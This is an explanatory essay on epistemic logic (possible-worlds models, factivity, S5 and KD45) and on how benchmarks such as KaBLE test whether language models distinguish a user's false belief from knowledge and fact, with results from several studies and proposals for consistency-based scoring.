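# Testing whether language models respect the logic of knowledge and belief

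## What the logic of knowledge and belief says

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that deals with knowledge and belief. It builds on the everyday distinction that a person can believe something false but cannot know something false. Suppose Mary believes that the pharmacy on her street is open, when it shut an hour ago. However confident she is, she does not know that it is open. If she had told a friend "I know it's open", she would have to take that back when she found the door locked, but she could still truthfully say "I believed it was open".

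The contrast matters for large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people now tell them their beliefs. A patient who types "I believe that antibiotics will cure my flu" is wrong about the medicine, since a virus causes flu, but he has correctly reported what he believes. A good reply has to account for both. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, argue that confusing fact, belief and knowledge can do harm in medical diagnosis, in legal judgments and through the spread of fake news. They add that researchers had mostly studied more complicated abilities, such as theory of mind (working out what other people think and want), and had neglected the simpler ability to tell these three apart. Mental health doctors often need to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat the patient, according to Nature Asia's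 *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the journal version of the same study. The 24 models in that study acknowledged users' false beliefs less readily than their true ones.

We need precise rules for "knows" and "believes" to say exactly what has gone wrong in such a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the English philosopher Ralph Strode had a fully general system of rules by 1387. Modern epistemic logic began with G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) explained both notions in terms of possible worlds.

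### Operators and possible worlds

The formal language has a letter for each simple statement (p, q and so on), the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then"), and two operators for each agent. K_a p means "agent a knows that p", and B_a p means "agent a believes that p". Operators can be nested, so K_a B_b p means "a knows that b believes that p". If there is only one agent, we can drop the subscript and write Kp and Bp.

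"Not" is easy to interpret, because the truth or falsity of p settles the truth or falsity of ¬p. K and B are harder. That the pharmacy is shut does not settle whether Mary believes that it is open. Hintikka's answer was to bring in other ways that things could be. A possible-worlds model, which logicians also call a Kripke model, consists of a set of worlds, a record of which simple statements are true at which worlds, and a relation for each agent between a world and the worlds that the agent cannot rule out there. It helps to draw the relation as arrows. A model that covers both knowledge and belief needs two sets of them:

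- A K-arrow from w to v means that, for all the agent knows at w, v could be the actual world.
- A B-arrow from w to v means that v fits everything the agent believes at w.

Kp is then true at w exactly when p is true at every world that a K-arrow from w reaches, and likewise for Bp and B-arrows.

Mary's case needs only two worlds. Let p be "the pharmacy is open". At w1, the actual world, p is false, and at w2 p is true. Mary remembers the old opening hours and has no doubts about them, so her beliefs admit only w2: one B-arrow goes from w1 to w2, another goes from w2 to itself, and there are no more. Her information is weaker than her beliefs. She is at home, cannot see the shop, and would have the same memory to go on whether it had shut or not, so K-arrows run from each world to both worlds. At w1 the clauses give these results:

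1. p is false, because the example makes it so.
2. Bp is true. The only B-arrow out of w1 goes to w2, and p is true at w2.
3. Kp is false. One of the K-arrows out of w1 goes back to w1, and p is false at w1.

Step 3 depends on the K-loop from w1 to itself. The loop is required because accurate information can't rule out the world Mary is actually in, and it prevents Kp from being true at a world where p is false. B-arrows don't need such a loop because beliefs can rule out the actual world. Mary's do, which is what being wrong means in these models.

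The arrows distinguish being wrong from not knowing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks, but in fact it contains only the hen. Zoe's K-arrows lead from the actual world to itself and to the world with both animals. Both worlds have a hen, so she knows there is a hen. Only one has a dog, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog. Mary's B-arrows all lead to worlds where the pharmacy is open, so she believes that it is open, but her belief is false.

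### The rules and the systems they make up

The models make it possible to state general rules and check what each one requires. The last column of the table gives the property the arrows must have for the rule to hold for every p.

| Rule | Formula | In words | Example | Property of the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure (axiom K in logic texts) | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | Whoever knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q | Mary knows that it is Sunday and that the pharmacy shuts on Sundays, so she knows that it is shut | None needed |
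| Factivity (T) | Kp → p | Whatever an agent knows is true | If Mary knows that the pharmacy is open, it is open | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| Consistency of belief (D) | ¬(Bp ∧ B¬p) | Nobody believes both p and not-p | If Mary believes that the pharmacy is open, she does not also believe that it is not open | Serial: every world has at least one arrow leading out |
| Positive introspection (4) | Kp → KKp | Whoever knows p knows that they know it | If Mary knows that the pharmacy is open, she knows that she knows this | Transitive: arrows from w to v and from v to u come with an arrow from w to u |
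| Negative introspection (5) | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Whoever does not know p knows that they do not | If Mary does not know that the pharmacy is open, she knows that she does not know this | Euclidean: arrows from w to v and from w to u come with an arrow from v to u |
| Bridge rule | Kp → Bp | Whoever knows p believes p | If Mary knows that the pharmacy is open, she believes that it is | Every B-arrow is also a K-arrow |

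Closure and the two introspection rules have counterparts for belief, with B in place of K, but factivity does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka and several later logicians treat factivity as the defining difference between knowledge and belief.

Factivity is guaranteed exactly when every world has a loop, an arrow to itself. If every world has a loop and Kp is true at w, then p is true at every world reached from w, including w itself. If some world w lacks a loop, let p be true everywhere except at w. Then Kp is true at w although p is false there, so factivity fails. Mary's B-arrows include no loop at w1, so Bp can be true there while p is false.

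Negative introspection works similarly. If an agent does not know p at w, some arrow from w leads to a world v where p is false. For any world u that the agent's arrows reach from w, the Euclidean property gives an arrow from u to v, so the agent does not know p at u either. Since this holds for every such u, the agent knows at w that she does not know p. Consistency can fail only at a world with no B-arrows leading out. At such a world, every statement counts as true in all the worlds reached, because there are none, so the agent believes everything, including both p and not-p.

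If p → q and p are both true at every world an agent's arrows reach, then so is q, regardless of how the arrows are arranged. Anyone who uses possible-worlds models of this kind is therefore committed to closure. They are also committed to necessitation, the principle that agents know every logically valid formula.

Logicians bundle the rules into named systems, all of which include ordinary propositional logic, closure and necessitation:

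- **S4** adds factivity and positive introspection. The arrows are reflexive and transitive.
- **S5** adds factivity and both introspection rules. The arrows form an equivalence relation, which means that they are reflexive, transitive and also symmetric (an arrow from w to v comes with one from v to w).
- **KD45** adds consistency and both introspection rules. The arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean.

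In S5, positive introspection is redundant because it follows from the other rules. Suppose the arrows are reflexive and Euclidean, and one goes from w to v. The loop at w and the arrow to v together give an arrow from v back to w, so the relation is symmetric. If another arrow goes from v to u, the Euclidean property at v gives an arrow from w to u, so the relation is also transitive. Textbooks often list positive introspection anyway, because it is a philosophical claim that people want to see and argue about.

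An equivalence relation sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two computer processors and three variables, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. Processor a can read x and y, and processor b can read y and z. Two states are indistinguishable for a exactly when they have the same values of x and y. "Knowledge" here means what holds in every state that matches the processor's readings, and all the S5 rules follow from this definition.

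S5 is a common choice for idealised knowledge and KD45 for idealised belief. Mary's example fits both, because her K-arrows form an equivalence relation and her B-arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean. Not all logicians agree on these choices. Hintikka's view of knowledge comes closest to S4, and others have argued for systems between S4 and S5, such as S4.2 and S4.4. For belief, some prefer K45, which is KD45 without consistency, according to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*.

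Combining S5 and KD45 with the bridge rule has the odd result that nobody can wrongly believe that they know something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the logician Frans Voorbraak. Suppose Mary does not know p. By negative introspection she knows that she does not know it, so by the bridge rule she believes that she does not know it. By consistency, she therefore does not believe that she knows it. In the two-world model, Mary believes at w1 that the pharmacy is open and also believes that she does not know that it is. Most people in her position would say that they did know. Adding the plausible-looking principle that whoever believes p also believes that they know p removes the difference between belief and knowledge, because Bp then implies BKp, which implies Kp. Although each rule looks harmless in the table, these results are a reason not to treat all the rules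 together as a description of people.

### Validity, and a way to test for it

A formula is valid when it is true at every world of every model whose arrows have the required properties. *Agent Interpolation for Knowledge* (Bílková, Fussner and Kuznets, 2025) defines S5 with several agents using all the models in which each agent's arrows form an equivalence relation. An inference is valid when no world in any model with the required properties makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A single counterexample shows that an inference is invalid, as Mary's two worlds do for the step from Bp to p.

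Validity can also be established by deriving a formula from the axioms. In S5, a formula can be derived exactly when it is valid. For the standard systems, a computer can in principle always determine whether a formula is valid, because any formula that is not valid has a finite counterexample, and the formula's length limits how many worlds that counterexample needs. Once everyone has agreed on the rules and on how to translate an English question into symbols, the correct answer is no longer a matter of opinion. Most disagreement is likely to be about the choice of rules and the translation.

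The validity of an inference does not depend on what p is about, which agent is named, or whether p is true. The definition of validity covers every way of making p true at some worlds and false at others, so p can stand for any statement. An inference that holds for a statement about pharmacies also holds for one about influenza or capital cities. The axioms apply to all agents alike, so replacing Mary with James throughout one instance of a rule gives another instance of it. The definition also covers every world, including those where p is false. For example, from "Mary believes that p" and "Mary believes that p implies q" it follows that Mary believes q, whether or not p is true.

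We can therefore test a language model by asking it a question whose answer the rules settle, then changing only the topic of p, the name of the agent and the actual truth of p. The correct answer stays the same, so if the model's answer changes, something other than the logic is influencing it. Suzgun and colleagues use a very simple question of this sort: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes for every p, and it is still yes when "James" or "Mary" replaces "I".

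Only false versions of p can reveal a program that skips the words "I believe that" and just checks whether p is true. Such a program will answer yes whenever p is true, and so get a perfect score on true statements without any grasp of belief. Questions about whether p follows from someone's belief in p need the same care. The answer to "Mary believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Does it follow that Berlin is the capital?" is no, even though Berlin is the capital, so a program that only checks whether p is true would get it wrong.

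Consistent answers are not sufficient either, since a program that always says yes is consistent. A test also needs changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing "believes" with "knows", because "Mary knows that p" implies p, unlike "Mary believes that p".

A question about knowledge, unlike one about belief, can have two answers that both respect the logic. One example is "James knows that the Earth is flat. Is the Earth flat?" The inference from Kp to p is valid, so someone who accepts the premise must answer yes. But the premise is false, because only truths can be known (factivity), and a sensible person might reject it and answer no. To score the question fairly, a tester has to make clear whether the model should reason from the premise or judge it.

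### Two questions about language models

Asking whether a language model respects the logic of knowledge and belief could mean two things. The first is whether the model reasons correctly about what James, Mary or the user knows and believes. The question "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is of this kind, since "I" is the user. The second is whether the model's own answers are coherent in the way that the answers of someone who knew or believed things would be. A model might handle every question about James correctly and still contradict itself about European capitals. A database of facts can be perfectly consistent even if it has no means of representing anybody's beliefs.

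The question about the model's own answers requires an account of what it means for a model to believe or know something. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) offers one, in which a model believes p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives. Because that requirement is weak, the paper also defines a stronger notion, which requires the model to believe everything that follows from p and nothing that implies not-p as well. These additions closely resemble closure and consistency. If the model meets all these requirements and p is true, it knows p in one of the senses the paper distinguishes.

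Fierro and colleagues' other four definitions of knowledge come from different traditions in philosophy. One requires a justification in addition to true belief, and another requires a belief that the model reached purely by aiming at the truth. A third, more pragmatic definition depends on whether believing p leads to correct predictions on related matters. The fourth treats knowledge as basic, rather than as belief plus something else. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions. Much of the research on what language models "know" has used a weaker test than any of these, counting a fact as known if the model fills in one blank correctly. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, a model might pass this test by completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but complete "The city which is the capital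 of Germany is called" with "Hamburg".

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues state that these rules are ideals. Real people do not know all the consequences of what they know, and many philosophers doubt that people always know what they know, or what they do not know. Even factivity is open to an objection from ordinary speech, since people claim to know something one day and admit the next that they were wrong. The usual reply, which preserves the rule, is that they never knew it and only thought they did.

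The idealisation affects the two questions differently. In tests of attribution, the answer key is open to dispute wherever the rule behind it is. A tester who marks yes as the only right answer to "James knows that p. Does James know that he knows it?" has taken a side on positive introspection. For the model's own answers, it is hard to decide how strict the standard should be. Every human being misses remote consequences of things they have asserted, so it would be strange to conclude from that alone that a model has no beliefs. Answering Berlin under one wording of a question and Hamburg under another is harder to excuse, since seeing the conflict takes hardly any reasoning.

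## Turning logical principles into test questions

To test a language model on a rule such as factivity, researchers have to turn the formula into questions in ordinary English and decide which answers count as correct. Suzgun and colleagues did both in KaBLE ("Knowledge and Belief Evaluation"), a benchmark, or fixed set of questions with an answer key used to compare models.

The test questions are built from 500 true statements in ten fields and a slightly altered, false version of each. For example, "Antibiotics kill bacteria" could become "Antibiotics kill viruses". Because the two versions share a topic and nearly all their words, a model that handles one correctly but not the other is probably reacting to the difference in truth. However, a small edit can produce a false statement that nobody believes, so putting "I believe that" in front of it may look like a slip.

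Suzgun and colleagues then put each of the 1,000 statements into 13 templates, which are sentences with a gap for p, to make 13,000 questions. The model had to choose between (A) Yes, (B) No and (C) Undeterminable. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 0. At 0 a model always picks the most probable next word, so a second run should give nearly the same answers. The October 2024 preprint covers 15 models, and the November 2025 journal version covers 24, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

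The table combines the answer key that Suzgun and colleagues published with the answer that follows from the stated premise alone. "Not fixed" means Suzgun and colleagues presume no definitive answer.

| Question | Accepted if p is true | Accepted if p is false | What follows from the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Yes | No, Undeterminable | Nothing (there is no premise) |
| p. Is it true that p? | Yes | Not fixed | Yes |
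| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | Not fixed | Yes, by factivity |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No, Undeterminable | Undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | Yes, Undeterminable | Yes, Undeterminable | Yes, if "really" adds nothing |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
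| Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The James question above, with "Mary does not believe that p" added to the premise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Mary question above, with "James does not believe that p" added to the premise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | Not fixed | Yes, by factivity twice |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does Mary know that p? | Yes | Not fixed | Yes, by factivity |
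| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does James know that p? | Yes, Undeterminable | Not fixed | Yes, by factivity and closure |

The answer key mostly agrees with the last column. One exception is when a user believes something true and asks whether it is true. The premise doesn't settle the question, because people can believe falsehoods, but only "Yes" is marked correct. These questions therefore test knowledge of the facts, and a model that reasoned strictly from the premise would get all 500 wrong.

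### Which rules the questions test

Suzgun and colleagues list four axioms in an appendix. Three are the bridge rule (whoever knows p believes p), factivity and closure. The other, on nested knowledge, is that if James knows that Mary knows that p, then James knows that p.

This nested rule is an instance of closure. Closure holds for any two statements, so we can put "Mary knows that p" in the place of one and p in the place of the other. With a for James and b for Mary, that gives

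K_a(K_b p → p) → (K_a K_b p → K_a p).

The part before the main arrow means that James knows that if Mary knows p, then p is true. That conditional is factivity applied to Mary. Factivity is valid, and by necessitation agents know every valid formula, so James knows this conditional. The part after the main arrow, which is the nested rule, therefore follows. Anyone who doubts that people know the consequences of what they know can doubt this rule for the same reason, though it is hard to imagine James missing such a short step. The answer key also accepts "Undeterminable", so it is more lenient here than the axioms.

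The templates cover less of the logic than the list of axioms suggests. KaBLE doesn't test the bridge rule, because no template has the form "James knows that p. Does James believe that p?" Only the last template in the table involves closure. In five of the templates, the right answer repeats a premise. Answering "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?" requires no rule about belief, only the principle that a statement follows from itself. Such questions can show whether a model has the more basic ability to treat p as part of what James believes, rather than judging separately whether p is true.

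KaBLE has no templates for consistency of belief or either introspection rule, all of which *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) lists as standard axioms. For example, it has no question like "James knows that p. Does James know that he knows it?" It also doesn't test belief revision, because no one in its questions learns something new and changes their mind.

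### Three ways for an answer to be right

We can call an answer right because it follows from the premise, because it is true, or because it would be sensible to say to the person who asked. These standards usually favor the same answer when p is true, but they favor different answers when p is false.

A user might type "I know that humans use only 10% of their brains. Is it true that humans use only 10% of their brains?" As with James and the flat Earth, "Yes" follows from the premise, but the factually correct answer is "No" because the claim is a popular myth.

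A model can answer "No" without ignoring the meaning of "know". Kp → p is equivalent to its contrapositive, ¬p → ¬Kp, so if p is false, the user does not know it, even if he says he does. A model that rejects the premise that the user knows p and answers "No" respects factivity as much as one that accepts the premise and answers "Yes".

Logic can't settle which of the two answers is right. The user's statement gives us Kp, and the fact gives us ¬p. Given factivity, these premises contradict each other, and both answers follow from a contradiction. Suzgun and colleagues sensibly set no correct answer here. They also set none for four other templates with a false p, so 2,500 of the 13,000 questions have no definite answer.

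This is a serious loss, because those were the questions on which factivity could have made a difference. When p is true, a model can ignore the words "I know that", check p against what it learned in training, and answer "Yes". The right answer also depends on what the user means by "know". Suzgun and colleagues assume the strict sense, but people often say "I just know it" to express a strong conviction. If the user in the example meant only that, his premise was a belief, and p doesn't follow from it.

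In conversation, a bare "yes" or "no" would rarely be enough. James Zou, one of KaBLE's creators, used the same myth in an interview, Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes the 10% figure, then asks what fraction of our brains he believes we use. Zou says the model explains that the figure is a myth and asks for more context, but does not acknowledge the belief. He objects that good advice depends on understanding what the particular person believes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify…*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School proposes that such replies first register what the speaker believes, then check the fact if appropriate. A model can do both in two sentences when it writes freely, but not when it has to pick one of three options,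 and the options don't indicate what the tester is looking for.

Belief confirmation seems to avoid this problem, but it relies on a strange question. If a user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?", then "Yes" follows from the premise, is true as far as anyone can tell, and is an acceptable reply. But people don't normally ask whether they hold a belief they have just stated, so a listener may look for another meaning, and "Am I right?" is an obvious guess.

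Something like this does happen with language models. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, put KaBLE's belief-confirmation questions to ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). In some runs they added an instruction about fact-checking. For false statements after "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", average accuracy was:

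- 48.3% with no added instruction
- 37.2% when the instruction required fact-checking
- 56.8% when it permitted fact-checking
- 80.7% when it forbade fact-checking

Nguyen and Salim also changed the order of the options and found no collapse in accuracy at any position, which counts against a mere preference for option (A). They call the problem task confusion, meaning that the models tend to answer whether p is true instead of whether the user believes it. So a low score on the bare question partly reflects how the models interpret it. That doesn't excuse all the errors, since "Yes" was correct under every instruction because checking a statement doesn't change whether the user believes it. Nearly one answer in five was still wrong when the instruction ruled out checking.

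Many tests of language models mix up these standards. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset for measuring factual accuracy and reasoning ability separately, criticizes benchmarks for often conflating the two.

It would help to know which standard people follow when they face the same questions. The KaBLE preprint reports no human baseline, and neither Stanford University nor Nature Asia mentions one in describing the journal version. People would presumably do very well on "Does James believe that p?", but it is much harder to guess how they would respond to "Do I really believe that p?" or to a false statement after "I know that". Their answers to those harder questions would be the best available guide to what a sensible reply is.

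### Scoring answers together

A program could do well on KaBLE without any grasp of knowledge or belief. Excluding the 2,500 questions with no fixed answer leaves 10,500. A program that always answers "Yes" gets all 6,500 questions with a true p right, along with 3,000 of the belief questions with a false p. That is 9,500 out of 10,500, or 90%. A program that answers "Yes" whenever p is true and "No" whenever it is false gets 7,500 right, or 71%. An overall average therefore means little, but the scores become informative when they are split by template and by the truth of p, as Suzgun and colleagues do.

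*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* describes the same difficulty. One of its tests used stories in which a character makes a tactless remark, and asked whether the character knew the background. The right answer was always "no". Meta's LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score, but so would any model biased towards saying that characters don't know things. The researchers therefore wrote three variants of each new story, one that suggested the character didn't know, one that suggested the character did, and one that was neutral.

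KaBLE lacks this kind of counterweight. Neither "No" nor "Undeterminable" is ever the only accepted answer, and replacing "believe" with "know" never changes one required answer into another. A simple remedy is to use statements the model can't check. If we hear only "Mary believes that her neighbour's bicycle is blue", we can't tell whether the bicycle is blue, but if we accept "Mary knows that her neighbour's bicycle is blue", it follows that it is. No outside fact conflicts with either premise, so only the verb can account for the difference.

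False statements can be useful too, if the tester scores several answers as a set. Suppose the premise is "James knows that humans use only 10% of their brains", and the model has to answer three questions about it. There are eight possible patterns of "yes" and "no", of which the bridge rule and factivity exclude three. These four patterns show how the scoring works:

| Is p true? | Does James know that p? | Does James believe that p? | Result |
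|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent: the answers accept the premise |
| No | No | Yes | Consistent: the answers reject the premise but leave James his belief |
| No | Yes | Yes | Violates factivity |
| Yes | Yes | No | Violates the bridge rule |

The tester no longer has to decide whether the model should have accepted the premise, only check that it never answers both that James knows p and that p is false. This would make the 2,500 unscored questions usable again. However, the three questions have to come with the same premise and instructions. A model does not contradict itself if it accepts for the sake of argument that James knows the 10% figure is correct, and elsewhere denies the figure when asked about it directly.

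Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built a test on this principle for ordinary logic, without knowledge or belief operators. They wrote 390 "case files", each containing a set of premises about something like scheduling or access control and about five related questions. For each question, the model labels a statement "entailed" by the premises, "contradicted" by them, or "unknown". "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the statement's negation, and "unknown" commits it to neither. A solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, then checks the commitments against one another and against the premises.

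DeepSeek-R1 often contradicted itself even though most of its individual answers were right. Without a prompt to reason step by step, it got 80% of the individual answers right, but only 56% of its sets of answers were consistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised these figures to 84% and 60%. When the model was shown the contradictions the solver had found and revised its answers, 94% of the sets were consistent and 85% of the individual answers were right.

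A model could pass such a test by answering "unknown" to everything. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17–19%. A test of factivity would have to be stricter and check for missing consequences as well as contradictions. If a model answers that James knows p but that the truth of p is undeterminable, its commitments don't contradict each other, but by accepting Kp it should have accepted p. The test also needs some questions with a fixed answer, like those about the bicycle, because a model that answers "No" to all three questions about James is consistent too.

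Translating answers into formulas is another source of error. Salla and colleagues had a language model do it, and about 93% of the translations they examined were correct. They leave modal logic, which includes epistemic logic, to future work. A tester could write the formulas by hand for sentences as simple as KaBLE's.

Joint scoring also works for probabilities, even where nobody knows the right answers yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a way to build sets of related questions about future events, such as P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q". Whatever happens, the probabilities of P and Q must add up to the same total as those of "P and Q" and "P or Q". To avoid pairing unrelated questions, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, the researchers had a language model rate 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check.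 Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical structure. The same approach would suit knowledge and belief. "James knows that p" can't be more probable than p, by factivity, or than "James believes that p", by the bridge rule. A model that gives "James knows that p" a probability of 70% and p only 60% has violated factivity, though it might well have answered "Yes" to both if asked yes-or-no questions.

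## Belief that need not be true

If all we know is that Mary believes p, we can't tell whether p is true. In her two-world model, the pharmacy is shut at w1 and open at w2, and at both worlds she believes that it is open. So Bp implies neither p nor ¬p.

Belief confirmation ("I believe that p. Do I believe that p?") needs even less logic, since the question only repeats the premise. The answer would be yes even with a made-up verb, because if Mary blicks that p, then Mary blicks that p. The answer shouldn't depend on whether p is true or who believes it, but many language models' answers depend on both.

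### What happens when the belief is false

In the 15-model preprint, Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy on belief confirmation, where the right answer is always "Yes", fell sharply when the user's belief was false:

| | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 92.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 22.0% |

When the false beliefs belonged to James or Mary instead of the user, average accuracy was about 81%. It rose to about 92% when the premise added that the other person did not share the belief. This is a little surprising, since an extra sentence containing "does not believe" could confuse a model. Perhaps the contrast between James and Mary makes it clear that the question is about who believes what.

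The journal version divides its 24 models into older and newer at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. According to Nature Asia, the older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and the newer models 34.3% less likely. For third-person beliefs, the figures were 15.5% and 1.6%. The newer models had almost stopped making the mistake about James and Mary but still made it about the user nearly as often as the older ones. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models were 95% accurate on false third-person beliefs and 62.6% accurate on false first-person beliefs.

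These averages cover very different models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 94.2% of users' false beliefs. DeepSeek R1 confirmed only 14.4% of them, but over 90% of the true ones. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. James Zou told Stanford University that he was surprised to find the problem in reasoning models too, since many people expect more reasoning to help.

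Models did worse when the question was "Do I *really* believe that p?", even though two of the three options count as correct, which should make it easier. Average accuracy in the preprint was 88.6% for true beliefs and 44.7% for false ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which did very well on the plain question, dropped to 63.6% on false beliefs.

"Undeterminable" is a defensible answer here, because people can be wrong about their own minds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Kate trusts her mother but says she distrusts her, because her therapist has told her so. The answer key already allows for such cases and rules out only "No", which nothing in the prompt supports. The word "really" often expresses disbelief, as in "Do you really believe that?", and may have led the models to answer "No".

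Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted in comments to Science Media Centre Spain that models verify claims less accurately after "I believe" than after "I know" or a plain assertion. Part of that decline may come from correct answers being marked wrong. A user's belief doesn't establish whether a claim is true, so the premise supports only "Undeterminable", but the answer key doesn't accept that answer when the belief is true.

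### Correcting too much and correcting too little

Some coverage reversed the finding. The summary at the top of Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* says that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". The publisher's press release, reproduced lower on the same page, says that the models did correct users who had only asked them to acknowledge a belief. A developer who believed the summary would train a model to correct people more often, which would probably lower its score on this test.

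This mistake is easy to make because language models also let false statements go unchallenged. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how often models object to a false statement when a user asks them to verify it and when the user mentions it while looking for other information. The models objected less often when the user only mentioned the statement, and they often mixed their objections with agreement, so a user could miss them. They also challenged a statement less if the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend.

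So models can't be checking every claim they come across. Something about belief confirmation must trigger the checking, and one possible cause is the format. The prompt includes instructions to review the information carefully and choose "the most accurate option", which sound like the instructions for an exam on facts.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

In an August 2026 study, Nguyen and Salim changed the verb to investigate what triggers this error. They tested ten models from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Each model answered belief-confirmation questions worded with "believe", then the same questions with 17 other expressions in its place. The correct answer was "Yes" in every version.

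The gap between accuracy on true claims and on false ones varied widely with the wording. It was 28 points for "believe" (the only verb Suzgun and colleagues had used), 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, meaning that models confirmed doubts about false claims more readily than doubts about true ones.

The study's largest gap, which occurs with "I vaguely remember that", is less damning than it looks because the answer key is most open to dispute there. Most linguists treat "remember that", like "know that", as implying the truth of what follows, so nobody can remember that the Berlin Wall fell in 1979, because it fell in 1989. A model that answers "No" to a false claim after "I vaguely remember that" may be rejecting the premise, which would be as legitimate as rejecting a false "I know that".

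A person can believe a falsehood, or even be certain of it, yet expressing certainty seems to prompt models to correct the claim. Nguyen and Salim asked models about claims in which the user said they were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% confident. From 0 to 80%, the five largest models answered at least 73% of questions correctly, and typically over 90%, whether the claim was true or false. At 100%, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than five. Models may be treating "I am 100% confident that p" as a claim to know p, which would be false if p were false.

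The grammar of some questions could have added noise. The published template produces "Do I am certain that p?" for some expressions if it is filled in literally. But awkward grammar can't explain the gaps by itself, because the questions about true claims were worded just as awkwardly.

The result for "seriously doubt" helps to identify which question the models were answering. Under Nguyen and Salim's task-confusion explanation, they were answering whether p is true. If so, a model asked "I seriously doubt that p. Do I seriously doubt that p?" should answer "Yes" more often when p is true. Instead, the models answered "Yes" to 54.4% of these questions when p was true and 69.1% when it was false. This fits better if they were answering something like "Am I right?", since a person who doubts a false claim is right to doubt it. The results for "believe" can't distinguish the two questions,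 because a person who believes p is right exactly when p is true.

### What the models wrote before answering

Most of the models wrote out reasoning before they chose an option. Nguyen and Salim used another language model to sort 9,000 of these passages by their main strategy. They also labelled a separate set of 200 by hand, and their labels matched that model's on 82.5% of them.

| Strategy | Share of passages |
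|---|---|
| Checking whether the claim is true | 42.9% |
| Analysing the wording or logic of the question | 28.6% |
| Noting that the question repeats the statement | 16.8% |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.4% |
| Calling the belief subjective and so undeterminable | 2.1% |

When the claim was false, passages that checked the facts led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for passages that didn't. Passages without fact-checking were about equally accurate on true and false claims, as the logic requires.

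In one example, Gemma 3 12B mistakes the user's question for one about whether a statement is true. The user "supposes" that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. The model begins, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then correctly points out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concludes that the answer is "No".

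These figures don't prove that fact-checking caused the errors, as Nguyen and Salim acknowledge. Some prompts might both encourage checking and be hard to answer. The instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking are a better test of cause, and they had much the same effect on other kinds of expression as on "believe" and its near-synonyms:

| Expression | False claims, no instruction | Checking required | Checking permitted | Checking forbidden | True claims, checking forbidden |
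|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% | 94.5% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% | 89.1% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% | 78.1% |

An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, tested nine models and found a similar rise on false claims, from 51% to 88%, when the instruction forbade checking.

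All three instructions end by describing the task as answering "the given question about the user's stated belief". The version that required checking told the model to check the facts *before* answering that question. The correct response was to check p, find it false, and still answer "Yes". Instead, accuracy fell below the level with no instruction. Misunderstanding the question therefore can't be the whole problem, because the result of the fact-check affected the answer even when the prompt stated what the question was about.

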